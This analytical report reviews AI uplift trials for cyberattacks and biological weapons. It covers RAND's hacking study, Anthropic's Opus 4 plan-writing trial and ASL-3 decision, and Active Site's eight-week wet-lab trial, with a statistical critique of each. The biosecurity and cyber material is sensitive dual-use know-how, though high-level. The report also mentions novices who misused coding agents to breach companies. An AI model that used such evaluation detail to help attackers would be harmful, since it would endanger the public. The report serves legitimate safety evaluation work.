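The fields differ partly because a biological attack requires laboratory work, which a test of the model alone leaves out. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so an agent can attempt every step and researchers can watch whether it succeeds. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. It also runs two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must work through. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Researchers can repeat such tests on each new model, whereas RAND's trial took five months and its models were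 out of date by the time the report appeared.

Developers' rules also give automated tests a larger role. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two common kinds of cyber threshold. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. A trial with human participants is relevant only to the first, while an agent test directly addresses the second and, if the agent succeeds, much of the first.

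### Does a novice directing an agent still need measuring?

When an agent can complete an attack from a simple prompt, a conventional uplift trial would reveal little. Most of the control arm would fail, most participants with the agent would succeed, and detecting the difference would not take 157 people. RAND's rerun is close to this case for its own challenges.

An agent's failure is much less informative, because a person may supply what it lacks. In Amazon's tests, Nova 2.0 Lite solved some challenges only when somebody guided it. In the university contest, human teams did better than agents at reverse engineering, although agents did better in every other category.

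The researchers who wrote the simple prompts in RAND's rerun had also designed the challenges, knew that each could be solved, and could tell when a process had hung. A practice exercise supplies the target and the goal, but a real intruder has to choose a target, recognise what is valuable on it and avoid being noticed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on a Hack The Box contest that gives some idea of how much people's skill still matters. It compared 120 teams using agents under human oversight with 958 teams without AI. The agent teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, and the best human-only team solved more than the best agent team. These ratios do not measure uplift, because teams chose whether to enter with an agent and those able to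 set one up may have been unusually capable.

Reports of real attacks suggest that agents can get a novice into a network but do not make the novice competent. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with coding agents but left serious holes in his own work. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (IT-Online, 2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users used an average of about 16 attack techniques, and the most skilled about 20. The gap is small, but a count of techniques does not show whether the attacks worked, and the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Selena Larson, a researcher at the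 security company Proofpoint, says that attackers' reliance on AI has led to many mistakes and little added sophistication.

Skill with AI may matter as much as skill in hacking. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 64% of participants with little security expertise but much AI expertise reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those with little of either solved at most one challenge. The groups were small, and the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had already practised something close to hacking. Safeguards also seem to obstruct people with little AI expertise most, since 91% of the errors caused by refusals were in their logs. An automated test with a helpful-only model cannot measure that protection.

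Novices with agents are therefore still worth studying, but comparing them with people who have only the internet would reveal little. A more useful study would compare novices directing an agent, experts directing the same agent, and the agent working from a fixed prompt. If novices did as well as experts, automated tests could safely stand in for the novices. The study would also need defenders who try to detect and stop the intruder, because a careless novice and a careful expert can earn the same score against a passive target. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including defenders in future cyber tests, even though this makes the tests more expensive and ties the results to the defenders' skill.

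## Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic used a trial of written plans, similar to RAND's and OpenAI's, to help decide how strongly to protect its new model, Claude Opus 4. It applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 but not to the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released the same month. Few uplift trials have so visibly influenced a decision about safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, though OpenAI and Meta had run trials of older models.

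Anthropic's safety policy pairs each capability threshold with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4 all had the baseline set, ASL-2. The stricter set, ASL-3, was for models that reached the CBRN-3 threshold, which was worded similarly to the later CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Plans written over two days

Anthropic describes the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants imagined themselves as an adversary and had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, research tools and no safeguards. Participants could use any other software,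 but nobody advised them on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

| Group | Average score | Published spread | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | ±13 | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% | ±11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% | ±13 | 2.53 |

Dividing the rounded averages gives 1.68 and 2.52, so the published ratios presumably come from unrounded scores. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

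Anthropic presents this result as an update to RAND's. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards and recruited novices, so the better result can't be credited entirely to better models.

### The earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had run two similar trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Participants had 12 hours over two days. Contractors from Sepal scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic judged the model to be far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 was sufficient, but warned that its next model might well need ASL-3.

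Deloitte later updated its rubric, and Anthropic reports a ratio of 1.53 for 3.7 Sonnet under the new version, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. If the new figure comes from the same plans, the change in marking lowered 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by more than a quarter, which is more than the difference between 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4. Anthropic does not explain what changed in the rubric.

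The scores for 3.7 Sonnet also varied much more among people who had the model (about ±20) than among those who did not (±9), so some participants evidently got far more out of it than others. One employee scored 91%, but Anthropic reports that nobody in these trials produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, so even a very high score did not mean that a plan would work.

### Where the cut-offs came from

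Anthropic judged the ratios against two cut-offs from its own threat analysis. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic had already published both figures with 3.7 Sonnet, so it did not choose them to suit the results for Opus 4. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic called the result close enough that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

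Anthropic says it meant the cut-offs for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence. To be conservative, it applied similar figures to written plans. The reasoning seems to be that a model helps more on paper than in practice, so one that stays below 2.8 on paper should be safely below it in practice.

That doesn't follow if the real-world ratio compares success rates, because a ratio of marks can be much smaller than a ratio of success rates. Suppose a participant's score were their chance of getting each key step right, and an attack needed three such steps. Someone in the control group would succeed 1.6% of the time (0.25 cubed), and someone with Opus 4 25% of the time (0.63 cubed). The ratio of marks would be 2.5, but the ratio of success rates would be 16. These assumptions are crude, and since every plan had critical failures,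 the true success rates were probably far lower in both groups. Still, a cut-off chosen to be cautious about success rates may be too lenient when applied to marks.

The upper cut-off may have been impossible to reach. It was five times the control group's 25%, or 125%, so if marks stop at 100%, no model could have reached it, however dangerous it was. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed this out for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They allow that the scale might go higher, since Anthropic did not publish its range.

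Anthropic also expressed the upper cut-off as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it means the gain divided by the assisted score, which fits, because the cut-off ratio of 5 then gives exactly 0.8. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, calls the trial's thresholds "absurd". That description is fair for the upper threshold, unless the scale goes above 100%. The lower one was achievable, since it required an average of 70% and Opus 4's group came within seven points of that.

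For 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also registered a standard in advance that did not depend on the control group. An average score of 80% among participants with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and an average below 50% would suggest that those participants had got several key steps wrong. Anthropic did not mention this standard in its account of the Opus 4 trial. The 63% average in that trial would have fallen between the two figures, but the trial used a new rubric, so the comparison is inexact.

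### How uncertain the ratio is

Anthropic published a "±" figure for each group without defining it, and gave no confidence interval for the ratios. The figure could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, or the 95% margin of error for the average. It is unlikely to be the standard error of the average, because individual scores in the control group would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points, close to the maximum possible on a 100-point scale when the average is 25.

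The intervals below assume nine people per group and use Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a ratio of two averages.

| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.6 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 3.3 |

On either reading, the interval for Opus 4 extends well past 2.8. Even with the narrower interval, a trial of this size would produce a ratio as low as Opus 4's more than a quarter of the time if the true ratio were 2.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because the ratio is calculated by dividing by that group's small average. If one of nine control participants had scored 50 points higher, the control average would have risen to about 31% and Opus 4's ratio would have fallen to about 2.1.

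Other small trials have the same weakness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two models with ten people each. Only two people in one group and one in the other scored above zero, so the group averages depended entirely on those three submissions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly criticizes Anthropic's later trials with experts, which also reported ratios without confidence intervals.

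The gain in marks is much better established than the ratio. People with Opus 4 scored 38 points more than the control group, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 51 points if the "±" is a standard deviation and 21 to 55 if it is a margin of error, so there is little doubt that they wrote better-scoring plans. The trial could not establish whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. With a measured ratio of 2.5 and the smaller of the two possible spreads, each group would have needed roughly 120 people to bring the ratio's whole interval below 2.8.

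A developer can prepare for this by deciding beforehand how to treat uncertainty. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that counts uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The researchers urge developers to specify such criteria in advance. Anthropic had specified how large an uplift mattered but published no rule for uncertainty. If it had required the whole interval to lie below 2.8, Opus 4 would have failed on either reading of the "±", while Sonnet 4 would have passed narrowly on one reading and failed on the other.

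### From the result to ASL-3

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, under the company's policy, a model needs the stricter safeguards if it reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. A result just under a cut-off is not enough to avoid them. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further work showed that it had not.

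The trial was only part of the evidence. Anthropic also had models complete two long virology tasks alone. A score below 50% would rule out the dangerous capability, and a score above 80% would rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's red teamers thought the model substantially increased risk in certain parts of the acquisition pathway. However, it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than 3.7 Sonnet and below the level of concern, which was 27. Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable.

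Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put stricter safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start learning from their use. So although the trial supported the decision to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, the company would probably have done so even if the group using it had scored somewhat lower.

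The new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and tightened its protection against theft of the model.

The main reason to act on "cannot rule out" is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected could do more harm than protecting a safe one. Unneeded classifiers would use some extra computing power and block some legitimate questions, but Anthropic could relax them later. If the model did need protection and lacked it, someone might use it to help cause a catastrophe before anyone had settled the question. Anthropic points out that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, so waiting for a firm answer would have meant delaying the launch or releasing Opus 4 without the protection. Ho and Berg thought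 the tests were not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon, but they judged the decision largely justified because the tests left the danger plausible.

The interval is wide, so this caution seems right. But a developer may be unable to rule out a danger either because the model is dangerous or because the test is weak, and a trial with nine people per group is unlikely to rule out much. The ASL-3 label is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous Opus 4 was.

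The same reasoning must also apply to models that a developer wants to clear, and Anthropic's case for clearing Sonnet 4 is weaker. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, which by Anthropic's own limits required further evaluation. Anthropic emphasised that these scores were too low to rule the capability in, but that does not mean they were low enough to rule it out. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one released. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept noting that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities.

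### What outsiders can check

Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, and shares the complete assessment only with its outside testing partners. Withholding the rubric is reasonable, since a list of the steps in a good plan, with marks for each, would help an attacker. It's harder to see the danger in explaining what "±" means, whether the marks stop at 100%, or exactly how many people were in each group. Anthropic also calls the participants novices without describing their education, and does not explain how it assigned them to groups or whether the graders knew who had used a model.

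The most important omission is an explanation of how Anthropic chose the cut-offs. Readers can see that 2.53 is below 2.8, but they cannot check why 2.8 is acceptable, and the conclusion depends on that. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but they say developers have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find because safeguards are a burden. They also acknowledge that Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. Critics had less to dispute with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta because those companies had given no clear cut-offs for individual tests.

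McCaslin and colleagues cite this trial as one whose value may be limited if third parties can't examine its method. For such tests, they recommend that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement with the results. Anthropic shared its assessment privately but published no such statement with the results. Reviewers raised the problem again in 2026, when *Review of the CB risk determination* objected that Anthropic had not asked third parties to verify its claims about Mythos 5.1 and the higher threshold, CB-2.

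Even full disclosure would not show whether people who write better plans can carry them out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. The trial was too small and its tasks too easy to establish that, and by September 2025 the company was helping to fund a much larger laboratory study.

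## The eight-week laboratory trial by Active Site

Two studies published in the winter of 2025–26 moved uplift research from written plans to laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran a pilot with ten people. Active Site ran a trial with 153, far more than any previously published laboratory trial of uplift.

### A pilot with ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the pilot. Ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it, a harmless task that took three days. Five, chosen at random, had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and anyone who failed could start again once.

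| | Internet and o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

On the first attempt, three of the five people in the o1 arm succeeded, compared with one of the five in the other arm. If o1 made no difference, chance would still put at least three of the four successes in its arm about 26% of the time. After the second attempts, the gap was one person. With five people per arm, a gap must be at least four successes to be statistically significant, so a trial of this size could detect an effect only if the model turned almost certain failure into almost certain success.

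The scientists on hand also helped participants in both arms when they got stuck, so that each could complete as much of the task as possible. A lone attacker would not have this help, and it may have hidden some uplift by getting people in the control arm past steps where they would otherwise have failed.

The researchers concluded that their task was too easy and recommended tasks that few or none of the control arm can finish. This is good advice only if the model helps many people finish. If 5% of people succeed unaided and a model raises that to 25%, a trial needs about 50 people per arm for 90% power. If the model raises it only to 10%, the trial needs about 470 per arm. Active Site chose a hard task and ran into this problem.

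The Los Alamos team went further and argued that significance testing doesn't suit uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail which mistakes people make at each step. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, similarly treats the failures observed in the pilot as more important than the success rates. Its title comes from an early version of the study, in which volunteers used a form of ChatGPT with voice and video. The model kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

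A success rate would not show that. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, and developers need some estimate of how much a model helps before they can decide whether it has reached a threshold. Active Site recorded participants' progress step by step and recruited what it thought were enough people to test for a difference.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

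The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues report that 81% of the participants were undergraduates and that half came from biological subjects. The participants averaged about 5 points out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Many therefore knew some biology, but few had much laboratory experience. They resemble the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

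Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the RNA in a sample. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task, and a list of supplies that included some they did not need. Their only laboratory training was in safety. They could repeat a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to measure liquids accurately, or spend ten days trying, before moving on. They also had to keep cells alive before attempting the virus.

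All participants took a four-hour course on language models and had access to the ordinary web. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control arm and gave the model-assisted arm models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

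The blocking seems to have worked. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control arm said they had used an AI tool, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions. Seven others gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

Active Site randomised people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions so that each arm would have enough bench space. By chance, 15 people in the model-assisted arm held a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven in the control arm. Any effect of this imbalance should have favoured the model-assisted arm.

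The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. Blind grading and a registered analysis plan also made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

### No gain on the main outcome

Active Site registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models made no difference, the group with models would still have at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time by chance.

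Few participants succeeded, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the model-assisted arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, so the figure is not evidence that models hinder people.

Hong and colleagues made some changes after registering the trial. They replaced the planned statistical test, which works poorly when successes are rare, with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly. On the second day, they added an easier standard for measuring liquids that let participants move on, because so few were passing. After the trial ended, they lowered the standard for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had not received enough material to reach it. They changed the test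 and the virus standard before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one arm.

### Single tasks and regular attenders

The plan also included a comparison for each task.

| Task | With models | Without | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
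| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1. Cell culture (growing cells) came closest to a significant result, with a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues had also planned a supporting "per-protocol" analysis of people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. In this group, 51 of 64 people with models succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 without (62.5%), a significant difference (ratio 1.28, p = 0.025).

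Leaving out people who stopped coming, most of whom had failed, raised the ratio only from 1.25 to 1.28 but pushed the p-value below 0.05. It also weakened the protection that random assignment gives, because people who give up on chatbots may differ from those who give up on search engines. Similar numbers left each arm, 13 with models and 12 without, which is reassuring but does not show that similar people left.

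The p-value of 0.025 also comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, on the grounds that each task measures a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks would have required a p-value below 0.0125. The models probably helped people grow cells, but the evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests.

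People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The average counts anyone who hadn't succeeded by the end as having taken the whole study period, so part of the six-day difference reflects how many people succeeded rather than how fast they worked. Hong and colleagues had planned this comparison as exploratory, and they found no clear difference in speed on the other core tasks.

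### Progress short of success

Success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail, because someone who never began counts the same as someone who produced one flawed piece of DNA. Active Site had therefore registered an intermediate milestone for each task. The model-assisted arm did better on the milestones for growing cells (75% against 64%), assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and measuring RNA (18% against 9%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. The arms were level at 13% on the virus milestone.

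In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided four of the tasks, all except measuring liquids, into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model-assisted arm was ahead on all but one, the last step in assembling DNA.

The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate tests. Someone can complete the fifth step of a task only after the fourth, so an early lead carries forward, and the same people attempted every task. Hong and colleagues allowed for the dependence between steps with a statistical model that compared how far each person got within a task. Across the four tasks, the estimated probability that people with AI models tended to get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

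That is fair evidence that the models helped people make progress, especially in getting started. Novices in RAND's hacking trial also gained most at the beginning of a challenge. But some of the effect could be due to confidence. Participants completed the first step of every task by reporting that they had started it, and people who knew they had an AI model to help them may have been more willing to try.

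### Pooling the tasks

After the planned analyses found so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. In their statistical model, a person's chance of success depends on general skill, the difficulty of the task and whether the person has AI. They assumed that AI helps by a similar but not identical amount on each task, so results from tasks with many successes can inform the estimates for tasks with few.

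From this, the researchers estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1. The interval for the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, happens to have the same upper limit, but it comes from a different calculation.

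This is the trial's best single estimate of uplift, though it is shaky. The researchers devised the analysis after the fact, and "a typical task" is an extrapolation from five tasks on which the observed ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.58. But the four versions of the statistical model they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

The ratio for a single task doesn't show how much AI helps with a whole project. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three, because 1.42 cubed is 2.9. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gave a much lower ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site presents that interval, rounded, as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice, although it comes from the later analysis and not the registered one.

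### Why so few people succeeded

The planners had expected the work to be much easier. In their simulations, 53% of the control arm would grow the cells, 58.5% would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus. Allowing for some people being good at both growing cells and producing the virus, they estimated that 18.8% of participants would complete all three core tasks without models and 40.4% would with them.

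The researchers' guess about growing cells was close, since 55% of the control arm succeeded. (Hong and colleagues write that this rate was much higher than anticipated, which seems to conflict with their own calculation.) But only 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. Expert consultations and pilot tests had led the researchers to expect that novices would find these tasks easier than they did.

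People also differed a great deal in ability. Nine people in the control arm produced the virus, and at least five of them also assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were independent, about two would have done both. The odds of growing cells nearly doubled with each standard deviation higher score on a test of nonverbal reasoning. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models' effect depended on people's background in biology or experience with AI, but subgroup comparisons need even more participants than the main one.

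Because so few people succeeded, the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the control arm's success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures. The control arm's odds were 5 to 71, so doubling them would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. To have a 90% chance of detecting that increase, Active Site would have needed about 440 people per arm, almost six times as many as it had.

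Given five successes in the control arm, 13 people with models would have had to finish for the result to be significant, but only four did.

### What forecasters expected

Active Site also arranged for outsiders to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table compares median forecasts for completing the core tasks with the planners' assumption and the actual result. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

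| | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they thought nearly a third of novices could do the work with only the internet. The groups were small and their forecasts varied, so it's uncertain whether virologists are worse at predicting this than superforecasters. But the virologists knew the work best and still badly overestimated how many beginners could do it, perhaps because years of practice make it hard to remember what beginners find difficult.

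In a commentary for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that experts had disagreed considerably about how much novices can do unaided. He considers the new baseline one of the main benefits of the trial, which took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million. His view is hard to dispute, because the trial established the baseline more firmly than the uplift. The 95% interval for the control arm's success rate is about 3% to 14.5%, which excludes both the planners' assumption and the virologists' forecast.

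The results changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and novices are only one possible source of either.

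### What the result rules out

The share of participants who completed the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with the models than without them, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval excludes both the 21.6-point gain that the planners had used to set their sample size and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians. In mid-2025, giving novices like these a chatbot for eight weeks did not make a large share of them competent at this work.

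The same data rule out much less when the effect is measured as a ratio. The planners had expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.1, and the forecasters' medians imply a factor of 2.25. Both figures fall inside the interval, which extends to 2.62. The two measures are consistent because only 6.6% of people succeeded unaided, so doubling that rate adds fewer than seven percentage points.

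Which measure matters depends on the threat. A gain of a few percentage points will rarely produce an extra success if very few people ever attempt an attack. But a doubling from a low base would matter a great deal if many people try, or if a single success could kill thousands. The trial could easily have failed to detect such a doubling.

### What it leaves open

One limitation is that participants had only 156 hours. Those with models were further along when the trial ended. With several more months, they might have completed more tasks than the control arm, or the control arm might have caught up. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials for this reason. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from any single task, because participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened later than others, and nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells.

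The tasks were also simpler than the project they represented. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps, and kept the tasks separate. Even the nine people who completed the core tasks never combined them into one process, so their success does not show that they could build a virus on their own. The low success rate may therefore overstate what novices could do in the real world, although the short time limit has the opposite effect.

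Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst an advanced model could do. The trial measured the models together with their users, who had only four hours of training. Joe Torres, another senior author, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave them answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". More practised users might have caught more of the errors. Righetti adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial of newly released models would miss the effect of those tools.

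A novice might also avoid doing the lab work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, suggests that someone could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The lack of manual skill that stopped most of Active Site's participants would then matter much less. The novice would still have to get the request past whoever runs the laboratory, which this trial did not test.

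The models are now well over a year old. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat with newer models would find. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7% for people using models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected after being surprised by how little the models helped, and Parry and colleagues note that AI has tended to beat forecasts of its scores on automated tests. But a repeat of the same size would be too small to test these forecasts well. If 11% of people succeeded with models and 6.6% still succeeded without them, Active Site would need about 700 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

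## What the laboratory trial's transcripts showed

A repeat with newer models might find more uplift, depending on why the 2025 models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey in text. If so, better chatbots may not help novices much more. Another explanation is that the models gave wrong advice, in which case newer models that make fewer mistakes could help much more. Active Site's logs, surveys and notebooks contain some evidence for each.

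### How participants used the models

Hong and colleagues report that people in the model-assisted arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

About 40% of the participants with access to AI models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model work out what went wrong. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers counted only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models. They could not export files from Claude, which accounted for a quarter of the text.

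Heavier users of the models were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded for the researchers to check. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling probably asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

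In the exit survey, YouTube ranked as the most helpful resource in both arms. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better than text for teaching sterile technique or showing what healthy cells look like, which fits the tacit-knowledge explanation. But they compared YouTube with each AI model separately, so YouTube could have ranked first even if more people found AI helpful overall.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Hong and colleagues infer that the disappointment came from the models' limitations and not from the difficulty of the work. The control arm's growing belief in the models is harder to interpret, since its participants were guessing about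 a tool they didn't have.

The transcripts suggest that the models' usefulness varied by task. Participants got step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models fairly easily. Helping with DNA assembly required the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but reached a correct request at about the same rate. This fits the trial's results, which were best for the models on growing cells and worst on assembling DNA.

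Some of the wrong answers may have resulted from how participants prompted the models. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more prompting skill than participants gained from their short training course. An expert might have got the right answers from the same model.

### Recounting one step

In his commentary for METR, Righetti asked how researchers could search hundreds of pages of conversation for wrong advice from the models. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, made this manageable by starting with a single step that had a known right answer. They published their analysis in November 2026 as *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

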